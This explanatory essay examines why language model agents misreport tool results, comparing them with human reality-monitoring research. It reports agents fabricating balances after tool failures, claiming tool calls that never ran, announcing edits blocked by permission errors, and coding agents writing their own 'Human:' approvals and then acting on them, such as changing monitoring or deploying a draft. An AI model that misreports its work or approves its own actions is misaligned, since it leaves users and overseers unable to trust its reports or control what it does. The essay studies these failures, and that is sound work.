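# Why language model agents confuse tool outputs with their own expectations

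## How an agent receives a tool result and how its report can go wrong

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) and adding it to the passage. A language model agent is a language model that can use tools, which are ordinary programs that search the web, query a database, run code or send an email. The agent picks a tool, gets some text back, and tells its user what it found or did. The user usually has only this report to rely on. Sometimes the agent gives a figure that the tool never supplied, or says an email was sent when the mail server had rejected it. Both are examples of a *misreport*, which is any statement by the agent about a tool call or its result that the record of the call does not support.

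Language models also state falsehoods when they have no tools, and people generally attribute these to gaps in what the model learned. Misreports are more puzzling, because in most of them the model had just read the right answer, or clear evidence that there was none.

### The agent loop

A bank's customer-service agent has a single tool, which looks up account balances. A customer asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, which was invented for a benchmark of failing tools in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the tool-use loop in five steps, which for this customer go as follows.

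1. The *harness*, the program around the model, sends the model the customer's question together with a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model writes a call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the account number, and stops.
3. The harness reads the call and runs the lookup.
4. The harness sends the model a new request with everything so far, which now includes the *tool result*, the text that came back from the lookup.
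5. The model continues from there. If it writes another call, the harness runs that one too; if it writes ordinary prose, the loop ends and the customer gets the prose as the answer.

Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own." It also doesn't receive the tool's code. When it writes its report, its only information about the call is the description from step 1 and the result from step 4.

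A tool result typically has two parts, the *payload* and the *response envelope*. The payload is the content the customer wants, and the envelope is the set of fields around it that indicate whether the call succeeded. If the lookup works and returns `{"status": "ok", "data": {"value": 1950.75}}`, the figure is the payload and the status field belongs to the envelope. The two parts can conflict, which causes many problems.

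A model's *context* is all the text it can read when it writes its next words, and the tool result goes into the context as more text. *Tool Calling*, a technical page from the developer Mistral, shows a complete exchange, in the form the model receives, in which a user asks for 2+2. The list of tools, the question, the call to a calculator, the calculator's 4 and the final answer form a single string, with no line breaks between them. Reserved symbols mark where the tool result begins and ends, and in the newer version of the format an identifier links each result to its call.

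These symbols are *role markers*. They label each stretch of the context as coming from the user, the model itself (the "assistant"), the operator who set up the system, or a tool. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, explains that a chat is still a sequence of tokens that the model continues. The markers work because training has taught the model what usually follows each one. A model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers, and if the harness leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Conventions for tool results also differ between companies. Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives them a "tool" role, whereas Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has developers return them in a message with the "user" role, inside a block that identifies the content as a tool result.

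The model has no separate channel for facts from outside. It writes its reasoning, its tool calls and its final report by next-token prediction, and it can write a tool result the same way. In Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from a course on agents, a Llama 4 model is given a weather tool and asked about London, but the harness does not stop the model after its call. The model writes the call, then writes its own "Observation" (partly cloudy, 12°C), and reports that weather as its final answer, although no weather service was involved. The lesson fixes this by halting the model just before the word "Observation", running the function, and pasting the real result into the model's own turn, where the invented one had been, with no tool marker around it. The model therefore has only the wording to distinguish a real result from an invented one.

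There is a more formal way to put the loop. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give an agent a belief state b_t, its picture of the world at step t. From its belief and its goal the agent forms a plan, which it turns into an action a_t; the world moves to a new state s_{t+1}; and the agent then observes

o_{t+1} = Z(s_{t+1}, b_t, a_t).

The surprising term is b_t, because it makes what the agent observes depend partly on what it already believed. But for an agent that works in text, the harness pastes the same characters into the context whatever the model expected. If expectation distorts anything, it does so afterwards, while the model processes the context and writes its next token.

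### What can happen to the balance query

The customer's question can lead to at least seven outcomes. In three of them, the lookup returns a corrupted payload and the agent handles it badly. The payload, which is Sethi and colleagues' example, has the status "ok" and the value `#Zx!!`.

| Outcome | Definition | What the customer hears |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | The tool returned a usable value and the agent passes it on | The balance is $1,950.75 |
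| Honest report of failure | The payload was unusable; the agent gives no value and the true reason | The account service returned something unreadable |
| Invented value | The payload was unusable; the agent supplies a value of its own | The balance is $4,182.30 |
| Relayed garbage | The payload was unusable; the agent passes it on as the answer | The balance is #Zx!! |
| False excuse | The payload was unusable; the agent gives no value and a made-up reason | I am not able to access account balances |
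| Ignored result | The tool returned a usable value; the agent answers without it | The balance is $2,400 (a figure the customer had mentioned earlier) |
| Claimed call that never ran | The harness executed no call; the agent describes a result | I have checked, and the balance is $3,075.20 |

*Fabrication* covers both inventing a value and relaying garbage. Relaying garbage counts even though the agent repeats exactly what came back, because the customer asked for a balance and `#Zx!!` is not one. A less obvious but more harmful form occurs when the tool returns an empty field and the agent reads it as zero, then tells the customer that the account is empty. If the agent passes on the garbage with a warning that it may be corrupted, Sethi and colleagues class the response as hedged rather than as fabrication, but models rarely give such a warning.

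The false excuse contains no wrong figure, so a test that checks only for wrong figures would pass it. It is still a misreport, because the tool's description includes exactly this lookup and the failure had another cause. Anyone judging such a refusal needs the tool's description, because the same sentence would have been true if the customer had asked for something the tool does not provide.

Papers use "fabrication" for different things, so their fabrication rates are not interchangeable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses it to mean asserting a specific result that the agent never obtained. In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) uses the label "Output-Fabrication" for cases where the tool worked properly but the model added invented details to the tool's output. Soni uses a separate label, "Result-Ignore", for cases where the model calls the tool but does not use the data it returns.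 This is *result-ignoring* in the table.

Soni's test for result-ignoring depends on *prior knowledge*, what the model would answer from training alone, without the tool. (Researchers also call it parametric memory, because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) The benchmark's simulated tools return values that contradict what a model plausibly remembers, so the final answer shows whether the model followed the tool. The answer does not show where a wrong value came from, and Soni says that "memorized prior" describes how the tasks were designed and makes no claim about the model's internals. In the bank account example, no model can remember the balance, because the account does not exist. But training data contains many bank balances, and $4,182.30 looks like one. Prior knowledge in this looser sense, of what an answer normally looks like, can fill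 a gap even when there is no fact to recall.

In the last row of the table, the agent has no tool result, and the harness can be part of the cause. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 agents, most of them on models from 2024 and 2025, in a harness that lets a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response. When a model does this, the harness accepts the answer and ends the episode before running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which the commercial models had no tool call executed. The share of runs in which an agent reported results without having executed any call ranged from zero for some models to 42.5% for one, and Gurram treats these figures as lower bounds. The figures depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, issued tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used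 its native calling format.

Misreports usually read well, so people can generally detect them only by comparing the answer with the record of the call. Three annotators judged answers using only a description of each task, and a majority accepted eight answers from agents that had run nothing. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% by crude word matching, but 5.6% on the same runs by a check against the tools' actual outputs.

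Agents can make the same errors with tools that act on the world. An agent may report that it submitted an order that is still a draft, or that it uploaded five files when two failed. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of mistakes that agents make without any attacker, calls this a "state false report". *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files into a shared hub on the storage service Box, without documentation for the interface. It tried the wrong feature, got null responses, checked the list of collections, found only "Favorites", and reported the task as done.

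### Disbelief, misleading tools and wrong choices

An agent can report a tool result faithfully without believing it. If the lookup returns a balance of minus nine billion dollars, the agent can pass on the figure and add that it is probably an error, or withhold the figure and explain why. The agent misreports the result when it attributes to the tool something the tool did not return.

Models can openly reject a tool result. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put wrong arithmetic, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a message labelled as a calculator's response and asked models to check the work. GPT-4o identified the error and rejected it in 26 of 30 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in only one.

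A misreport can therefore contain a true value. If the calculator returned 96 for 5 × 16 and the agent writes that it returned 80, the product is correct but the report is false. If the agent had written only that 5 × 16 is 80, it would have ignored the result without misreporting it, since anyone can work out a product without the tool. But only the tool could have supplied the balance of ACCT-88213-K, so an agent that writes "the balance is $4,182.30" implies that the tool returned that figure, even without mentioning the tool.

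An agent can also faithfully report a misleading result. A formatter, the code that turns the tool's internal output into the text that the model reads, can lose information. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) includes an audit procedure for finding such losses, such as a list that the code cut short without notice or an estimate that looks like a value from a record. If the bank's software estimates a balance and the formatter drops the word "estimated", an agent that passes on the figure misleads the customer, but the error is in the formatter. The agent's report should be judged against the text that the agent received.

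Choosing the wrong tool is also a separate failure from misreporting a result. An agent that searches the bank's help pages for the customer's balance, finds nothing and says so has chosen badly but reported truthfully. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line between actions that are merely wrong and actions based on fabricated or misperceived information. In one example, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its click on the second colleague's name failed, and the screen still showed the chat with the first. The agent acted as if the click had worked and sent the second colleague's details to the first.

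One run can contain both a mistaken action and a false report. In an example from *HINTBench*, an agent with read-only access tries to edit a title, gets a permission error, and announces that it has changed the title. Under the benchmark's rules, annotators judge the attempt and the announcement separately. The announcement needs explaining here because the error message was in the context when the agent made the claim.

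### Five candidate explanations

Misreports have five main explanations, and more than one may apply in the same case. The model may fail to distinguish what a tool returned from what it wrote or expected itself, much as people can confuse what they perceived with what they imagined. The transcript may be so long that the model fails to find or use a result still in its context, or the harness may have removed the result to save space. The model may rely on prior knowledge over a tool result that conflicts with it. The tool may have failed without signalling an error, returning a success status with an empty, corrupted, partial or stale payload (an *unsignalled failure*). Finally, training may have rewarded complete and welcome answers, so the model produces one regardless of what the tool returned.

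## How people confuse what they perceived with what they imagined

Psychologists studied how people can remember something but forget where the memory came from long before language model agents existed. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives everyday examples such as wondering whether you took your medication or only thought about taking it, and telling a joke to the person you first heard it from.

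*Source monitoring* is working out where remembered information came from. *Reality monitoring* is the part that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or otherwise generated themselves. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye published a theory of reality monitoring in 1981. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay expanded it into the *source-monitoring framework*, which covers judgments about all kinds of sources, such as which of two people told you something.

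### Memories have no source labels

The framework's central claim is that a memory has no label specifying where it came from. People infer the source from the memory's features, as Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) explain in *Monitoring what is real*, which Johnson co-wrote. These include sensory detail (such as colour or pitch), context (such as time and place), meaning, emotion and *cognitive operations*, which are traces of mental work such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

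On average, memories of perceived events have more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events have more traces of the mental effort of imagining them. People use these differences to infer where a memory came from, but they can be wrong because they imagine some things in rich detail and some thoughts come without effort. In one of Johnson's experiments, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were later more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own.

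Remembering the mental work of producing something can also help people identify its source. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had college students produce words in two-person conversations while others listened. The speakers were later better than the listeners at identifying who had produced each word. Each speaker could also remember thinking of half the words, while the listeners could only try to tell two outside voices apart.

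An agent's context differs from human memory because role markers label each stretch of text with its source. Researchers have since given versions of these memory tests to language models to see whether they keep track of the source.

### Testing memory for sources

In a typical experiment, people perceive some items and imagine others, then take a test they know is coming, in which they sort the items by source. Garrison and colleagues tested 45 English speakers on 288 well-known word pairs, such as "Laurel and Hardy". On some trials, participants saw or heard the whole pair. On others, they got only "Laurel and …" and had to supply "Hardy". They then said the pair, aloud in half of the blocks and silently in the rest. After every 24 pairs, they took a test that mixed the first words of those pairs with 12 new words. For each word, they answered whether they had perceived its partner, had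 imagined its partner, or had not studied the word at all.

The test measures whether people recognise an item and whether they know its source. Participants recognised the pairs they had completed themselves better than the pairs they had perceived (89.8% against 82.8%, corrected for false recognitions). But they were worse at identifying the source of imagined words when the pairs came through headphones than when they appeared on a screen. Inner speech resembles hearing more than reading, so a word someone has silently supplied is easier to mistake for one they heard than for one they read. Remembering a word well therefore doesn't guarantee remembering its source. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) make the same distinction in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*: people can recognise an item from partial information, but need more complete information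 to attribute it to a source.

Healthy people are fairly good at telling what they perceived from what they imagined. In *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2017), volunteers correctly judged whether they had seen or imagined about 85% of the words they recognised. Their accuracy was 92% to 93% when judging whether they or the experimenter had spoken the words.

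An *externalising error* is mistaking something self-generated for something that came from outside, and an *internalising error* is the reverse. Garrison and colleagues found a higher rate of externalising errors than internalising errors, as many earlier studies had. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of thinking of something, so when a memory has no trace of that effort, they conclude that it came from outside.

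The largest study found the opposite, that people mistake heard words for imagined ones more often than the reverse. Moseley, Aleman and colleagues (2021), in *Correlates of Hallucinatory Experiences in the General Population*, analysed source memory in 1,375 people. Participants saw 48 words one at a time and were told either to listen to a recording of each word or to imagine hearing it. They then labelled these words and 24 new ones as heard, imagined or new. They got 65% right, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. On average, they labelled 6.26 heard words as imagined and 4.04 imagined words as heard.

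A difference between the tasks might explain this. Moseley's participants read every word on the screen and only had to imagine its sound, whereas Garrison's had to come up with the missing word. The scoring also differs, because Moseley and colleagues counted the errors of each kind, while Garrison and colleagues calculated source confusions as a share of all errors on each type of word, including forgotten words. Suppose someone studies 100 imagined and 100 perceived words and confuses the source of five in each group. If they also forget five imagined words and 15 perceived ones, confusions make up half of their errors on imagined words but only a quarter on perceived words. This looks like an externalising bias, even though the number of confusions is the same in each direction. Garrison's participants did forget fewer of the imagined words, so the score may exaggerate the bias.

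### Sensitivity and bias

Someone who often says "I heard it" about imagined words may be bad at telling heard words from imagined ones, or may favor that answer when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person distinguishes two kinds of item, and *response bias* is how strongly they favor one answer over the other.

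Moseley and colleagues also ran a listening task that shows how the calculation works. In the laboratory, 594 people listened to 72 bursts of noise, half of which had a faint speech clip in the middle, and answered whether they had heard speech. A "yes" when there was speech is a hit, and a "yes" when there was none is a false alarm. The average hit rate H was 74.39% and the average false-alarm rate F was 23.29%. The formulas are

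d′ = z(H) − z(F)

β = exp{[z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2}

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. For a listener with exactly the average rates, z(H) is 0.655 and z(F) is −0.729. This gives

d′ = 0.655 − (−0.729) = 1.38

β = exp{(0.531 − 0.429) / 2} = 1.05

A d′ of 0 would mean that the listener couldn't tell speech from noise. A β of 1 is neutral, and a higher value means the listener is more reluctant to say "yes", so this listener is almost unbiased. Another listener, with 85% hits and 36.4% false alarms, also has a d′ of 1.38, but a β of 0.62. That listener can hear the difference just as well, but needs less evidence before reporting speech.

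The same measures work for memory if answering "heard" counts as a hit for a word the person heard and a false alarm for a word they imagined. The remedy depends on whether a person is biased or insensitive. A warning might make someone biased toward answering "heard" more cautious, but it would not give an insensitive person better information.

It also clarifies a dispute about hallucinations. A long-standing theory holds that people hear voices when they mistake their own inner speech for someone else's. In Moseley's listening task, people who reported more hallucinatory experiences had somewhat lower β (a correlation of −0.17), meaning they were readier to report speech, but hallucinatory experiences had no clear relationship with d′, the measure of how well they detected it. In the memory task, hallucinatory experiences were unrelated to how often people took imagined words for heard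 ones. An earlier meta-analysis had found such a link in both patients and the general public, but *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* notes that its clinical studies had a median of only 30 participants. Moseley's result is strong evidence against a link in the general population, but it does not settle whether one exists in patients.

### What makes confusion more likely

The framework predicts more errors when the memory of an imagined event resembles that of a real one. Kensinger and Schacter, in *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task*, describe two ways this can happen. People may imagine something so vividly that they later remember sights and sounds, or an image may come to mind automatically, leaving little memory of mental effort. Thoughts that took little effort can therefore be especially hard to recognise as one's own.

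The source people assign to a memory can also depend on details from other memories. In three studies reported in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it looked like, or was conceptually related to, something they had seen. The more perceived objects it resembled, the more errors they made.

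People also use their expectations to judge where a memory came from. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who can't remember where they read a political claim, and who may decide it was in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's position. This usually works because content and source tend to go together, but it misleads people when an event defies expectation. Researchers disagree about whether expectations affect more than guessing. Some think they can also change how people first link an item with its source, especially when people are paying little attention. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* describes evidence that people remember expected and unexpected sources equally well, and rely on what is typical only when they have to guess.

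*Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment* lists more ordinary conditions that contribute to this confusion: similar sources, repeated experience of an event, and a long delay, during which people forget details that would have identified the source.

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, an effect psychologists call *imagination inflation*. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, describe the procedure that Maryanne Garry and colleagues introduced in 1996. Participants rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, they imagined four of eight events they had rated as unlikely. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the original forms and asked for the ratings again. Confidence rose for the events participants had imagined.

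Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy objected in 2001 that very low ratings tend to rise on a second attempt anyway, because some of them were low by chance. Garry and colleagues agreed that this had contributed, but replied that it should affect all unlikely events equally, and the ratings had risen more for the imagined ones. Another problem with childhood events is that nobody can be sure they didn't happen. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this by having people perform some simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagine performing others. Participants later claimed to have performed some of the actions they had only imagined, and did so more often after imagining them repeatedly.

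There are two main explanations for why imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened. They may remember what they imagined and mistake it for a memory of the event. Or imagining the event may make it feel familiar, and they may treat that familiarity as evidence that it happened. Familiarity probably plays some part, because confidence also rises when people only explain how an event could have happened, or paraphrase a description of it, without picturing it in any detail.

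Imagining can also make memory more accurate. After reading that a karate champion hit a cinder block, people often remember reading that the champion broke it. *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences* (Maraver, Lapa and colleagues, 2021) reports that imagining the action in such sentences made this mistake less common. Earlier experiments had found a similar benefit with lists of related words. Whether imagining helps or hurts seems to depend on the task. It may give people a more distinctive memory of what they read, but also an image that they can later mistake for something they did.

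### Confusing imagination with what is in view

Most of this research tests memory, but people can also confuse perception with imagination while they are looking. In 1910 the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects at a certain spot on a wall while she secretly projected faint images of the same objects there. None of them noticed the projections. One remarked that "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real." These were internalising errors, because people mistook real images for imagined ones.

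Later results on the Perky effect have been mixed. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) cites experiments by Segal and Fusella in which imagining something made people less sensitive to real stimuli, particularly when they imagined and perceived with the same sense. But Farah and Smith found that imagery could make a stimulus easier to detect. The original experiment is also hard to repeat, because once participants realise that real images may appear, they start looking for them.

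Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, got round this by recruiting hundreds of people online and giving each only one critical trial. Participants looked at flickering visual noise and imagined a grating, a pattern of parallel stripes, tilted to the left or right. They did this ten times and rated the vividness of their imagery each time. On the tenth trial, a real grating gradually appeared in the noise until it was just visible. Its tilt either matched the one the person was imagining or was perpendicular to it. Participants then said whether there had been a grating on the screen or they had only imagined it.

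The experiment was designed to distinguish three accounts. In the table, X is the strength of the signal from the screen, V is the strength of the imagery, and α is a weight on X. In each account, a person judges the grating real if P, their evidence for it, exceeds a threshold T.

| Account | Evidence that the grating is real (P) | Experienced vividness of imagery | Prediction when the real grating matches the imagined one |
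|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | X | V | Imagery makes no difference |
| Perky effect | αX − V | V | Fewer people judge the grating real |
| Mixed signals | αX + V | αX + V | More people judge it real, and those who do report more vivid imagery |

The results fit the mixed-signals account. Of the people who saw a matching grating, 41% judged it real, compared with 25% of those who saw a perpendicular one. In the matching group, people who judged the grating real also rated their imagery as more vivid than those who thought they had imagined it (3.12 versus 2.16 on a five-point scale).

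This is the *reality-threshold model*. Suppose the threshold T is 2.5, α is 1, the real grating has a strength of 1 and the imagery has a strength of 1.8. If the two match, the total is 2.8 and the person judges the grating real. If they differ, they count as evidence for different gratings and neither reaches the threshold. Imagery with a strength of 2.6 would cross the threshold even with nothing on the screen.

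Dijkstra and Fleming tested that last possibility with another 339 people, who never saw a real grating. About 40 of them (12%) made an externalising error by reporting one anyway. They rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did (2.8 against 2.29).

The model is simple and fits most of the data, but it has limits. The gratings were barely visible, so the result may not extend to clear images. The first experiment also excluded 128 of its 400 recruits, mostly because they could not reliably tell the two tilts apart. And people whose imagery had been more vivid on the earlier trials were more likely to report a grating that wasn't there, but also more likely to dismiss a real grating as imagined when it matched what they were picturing. A threshold shared by everyone does not explain the second mistake. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set the threshold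 in the right place.

They offer several explanations for Perky's contrary result. It may have been a fluke in a small sample. The threshold may also depend on context. In 1910 few people would have suspected a hidden projector, so they would have needed stronger evidence to conclude that an image was real. Or Perky's participants may have experienced the image as real but reasoned that it couldn't be, which would fit the remark Perky recorded.

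This model partly conflicts with Johnson's framework, in which traces of deliberate effort help people recognise a memory as their own. Dijkstra and Fleming's participants knew they were imagining on purpose, yet they do not seem to have discounted their imagery. Effort may be more useful as a cue when people later recall an event than while they are imagining it. Brain imaging has not yet settled how people distinguish perception from imagination. *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis, found only nine suitable studies of reality monitoring, with 172 participants in total, and few brain regions passed the stricter statistical test.

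### How people correct themselves

The source-monitoring framework allows for a slower check, in which people compare a memory with other things they know. Garrison and colleagues give two examples, neither of which requires the memory itself to contain better information: a person may start to doubt a memory when someone else who was there contradicts it, or become more confident in it after finding a train ticket from the journey.

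Cues about a memory can also help people, though one cue may not be enough. Dudek and Polczyk describe an experiment by Stefanie Sharman and colleagues that tried to protect people from imagination inflation. Some participants imagined childhood events through their own eyes. People more often recall old memories as if watching themselves from outside, so this should have made the imagined events feel different from real memories. Some first answered questions about how plausible the events were, which gave them another explanation for why the events felt familiar. Neither cue was enough alone, but participants who had both showed no inflation.

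Dudek and Polczyk used similar cues in a study of 279 people and found no relationship between habitual distrust of memory and imagination inflation. Making people temporarily distrust their memory did not have the expected effect either, even when they had cues to help them tell imagined events from real ones.

A more direct approach is to link details to their sources while the event is happening. In *Binding an Event to Its Source at Encoding Improves Children's source monitoring* (2017), a study of 94 children aged three to eight, the experimenters pointed out details to some of the children and told them where each detail came from. These children later made fewer source errors than children who had no such help. The researchers think the children who were helped had linked each detail to its source when they first learned it, so they had less to infer later.

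## Do models keep track of where information came from?

Role markers help an agent in much the same way that the experimenters helped the children. According to the source-monitoring explanation, agents misreport because they confuse their sources despite this help.

### The case for source confusion

Suppose the bank's agent writes in its reasoning, before the lookup, that the customer probably has around $4,000. The lookup returns `#Zx!!`, and the agent makes several more calls before writing its report. The guess and the tool result are both in its context, but only the guess looks like a balance. If the model treats the guess as something the tool returned, it makes an externalising error.

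The strongest version of this argument comes from *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026), which proposes that transformers, the design behind most language models, have no dedicated mechanism for tracking sources. Training can teach a model to use role markers, but nothing in the design forces it to, and attribution may get worse as a conversation grows. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the invented London weather well. It would also explain why misreports sound so confident, since an agent that mistakes its guess for a tool result has no reason to hedge.

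However, this argument does not explain errors that occur before the agent has written any figure of its own. If its first words after the corrupted payload are "Your balance is $4,182.30", there is no earlier figure in its writing that it could mistake for the tool's. To cover such cases, the explanation has to include figures that the model expected but never wrote down, which makes it much harder to test.

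### Agents that mistake their own messages for the user's

The clearest everyday examples involve user messages rather than tool outputs. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview an article and list its five worst typos. The agent listed five, then wrote: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

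On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code, while monitoring training runs in a loop, sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then acted on it. Some of these messages contained instructions to change how it was monitoring, and it followed them. Another user replied that the agent had asked whether to commit some changes and then written the approval itself. When the user objected, the agent agreed that the user hadn't written the approval and said it would disregard it.

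Anecdotes can't settle whether the model or the harness causes these mix-ups. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) first blamed the harness for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model correctly followed a wrong marker. But readers then described similar problems with other interfaces and models, often when a conversation was near the context limit. If a model writes "Human:" within its own turn, the marker still identifies the text as the model's, but the model is going by the wording. The anecdotes also don't show how often the mix-ups happen, because people mostly notice them when the agent gives itself permission to do something harmful.

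Assistants have related problems in group conversations. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the research, reports that assistants attribute information to the wrong participant or merge several people's beliefs.

### A memory test for six models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) ran a controlled test adapted from the word-pair task that psychologists use with people. They tested six open models, all well behind today's leading ones: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and two of Meta's larger Llama models.

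In each trial, the model receives either a pair of words or a single word followed by a blank. It must copy the second word exactly or fill the blank with an English word it has not already used, then rate how related the two words are. Later, it answers whether the second word was "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the source question came either in the same reply as the word or two turns later. All six models identified their own words perfectly. This was an easy test, because the message with the blank was still nearby, and a model that tended to answer "internal" would get these items right anyway. Results for supplied words varied much more, and all the errors were internalising ones, in which a model claimed a supplied word as its own. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, got 94.4% of supplied words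 right when it answered everything in one reply and 100% when the questions came in separate turns. The smallest Gemma model got only 47.9% right in separate turns.

The second experiment added a delay. A model first went through 10 or 20 pairs, half of them complete. Then it saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second word had come from. In half of the conversations, it received feedback after every answer. Ranjan and colleagues ran 200 conversations for each model in each condition, 4,800 in total. The table gives the average accuracy and two measures calculated from it.

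| Condition | Supplied words correct | Self-generated words correct | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.50% | 56.68% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The models had gone from recognising their own words perfectly to getting most of them wrong. Yet the delay consisted only of more text. The earlier messages remained in the conversation, so a model could in principle look back and see whether a message had contained a second word or a blank. (Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at their software's default. If a conversation outgrew it, the earliest pairs would have been missing.)

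### A bias towards "external"

The accuracy figures suggest that the models remembered supplied words better than their own. Signal detection theory gives a simpler explanation. Ranjan and colleagues count "internal" as a hit for a self-generated word and as a false alarm for a supplied one. Without feedback, the hit rate H is therefore 38.46%, and the false-alarm rate F is 100% − 76.34% = 23.66%. They measure bias with c, which is zero for an unbiased judge and positive for one who is reluctant to answer "internal":

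d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.293 − (−0.717) = 0.42

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ (−0.293 − 0.717) = 0.51

An unbiased judge with the same d′ would get about 58% of each kind of word right, so the gap of 38 percentage points between the two comes entirely from the bias. Overall, the models answered "external" 69% of the time. Someone who ignored the words and answered "external" at random that often would score 69% on supplied words and 31% on self-generated ones, close to the models' own scores.

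These values of d′ and c are only illustrative, because averaging accuracy across six models hides large differences between them. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated d′ for each conversation separately, most models scored near zero without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the exception, averaging 2.01 after 10 pairs. One version of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma attributed every one of its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations.

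Most of these models may score better on supplied words only because they tend to answer "supplied". If a model can barely tell its own words from supplied ones, that tendency is enough to produce the gap. Ranjan and colleagues instead interpret the gap as support for the source-monitoring framework, in which perceived items leave richer sensory and contextual detail. A tendency to answer "supplied" would be harmful in an agent, because the agent would credit its own guesses to outside sources.

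Feedback removed the average bias, but average accuracy stayed at about 57%. The effect varied widely between models. After 10 pairs with feedback, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.28, while the smallest Gemma fell to −0.95. A negative d′ means that the model partly distinguished the sources but tended to swap their labels.

Across the second experiment, the models were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. When Llama 3.3 was most accurate, it tended to be more confident in its errors than in its correct answers. Asking models like these how sure they are that a value came from a tool would probably not catch many mistakes.

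### When a model miscopies what it has just read

Sometimes a model failed before it reached the source question. It had to copy the second word of a complete pair but wrote a different word. If the message supplied "doctor" and "sick", the model might write "nurse". Ranjan and colleagues call this a *reading hallucination*.

It is the closest experimental match to an agent that overwrites a tool result. The latest message contains the correct value intact, and the model's task is to pass it on. An agent that receives a balance of $1,950.75 and reports $2,400 has failed in much the same way.

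In the first experiment, the smallest Gemma model miscopied 63.2% of supplied words when it had to do everything in one reply, and 10.4% when the steps were in separate turns. But one of the 27-billion-parameter versions did worse with separate turns, going from no copying errors to 14.6%.

Copying errors were also the strongest predictor of wrong source judgments in that experiment, partly because of how the question was scored. If the model replaces "sick" with "nurse" and then says that the second word was its own, the scoring counts the answer as wrong, even though "nurse" was the model's word. The model's mistake was the copying error, which a better memory for sources would not have prevented.

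A model can also copy a word correctly but misjudge its source. With separate turns, the smallest Gemma copied far more words correctly, but its source judgments for those words fell from 100% correct to 53.5%. In the second experiment, excluding miscopied words raised accuracy on supplied words only to 79.1% without feedback. Delay therefore caused source errors even for words the models had copied correctly.

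Feedback made copying worse, even though it flagged each word that did not match the supplied one. It almost quadrupled the odds of a reading hallucination in the shorter conversations and raised them even more in the longer ones. Llama 3.3 again did much better than the rest and rarely miscopied anything, so not all language models have this problem, even among the older ones.

### Do models go by the marker or the wording?

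An agent could avoid source confusion by relying on role markers. Chen and colleagues, who put wrong sums in a calculator's response, also tested how much these markers matter by placing an identical wrong claim in the model's own reasoning, a user message, a tool result, or a block of stored memory. On arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved correctly, the model adopted the wrong value about 83% of the time when it appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it appeared anywhere else. The experimenters wrote the claim in every case, so the model was responding to where the claim appeared.

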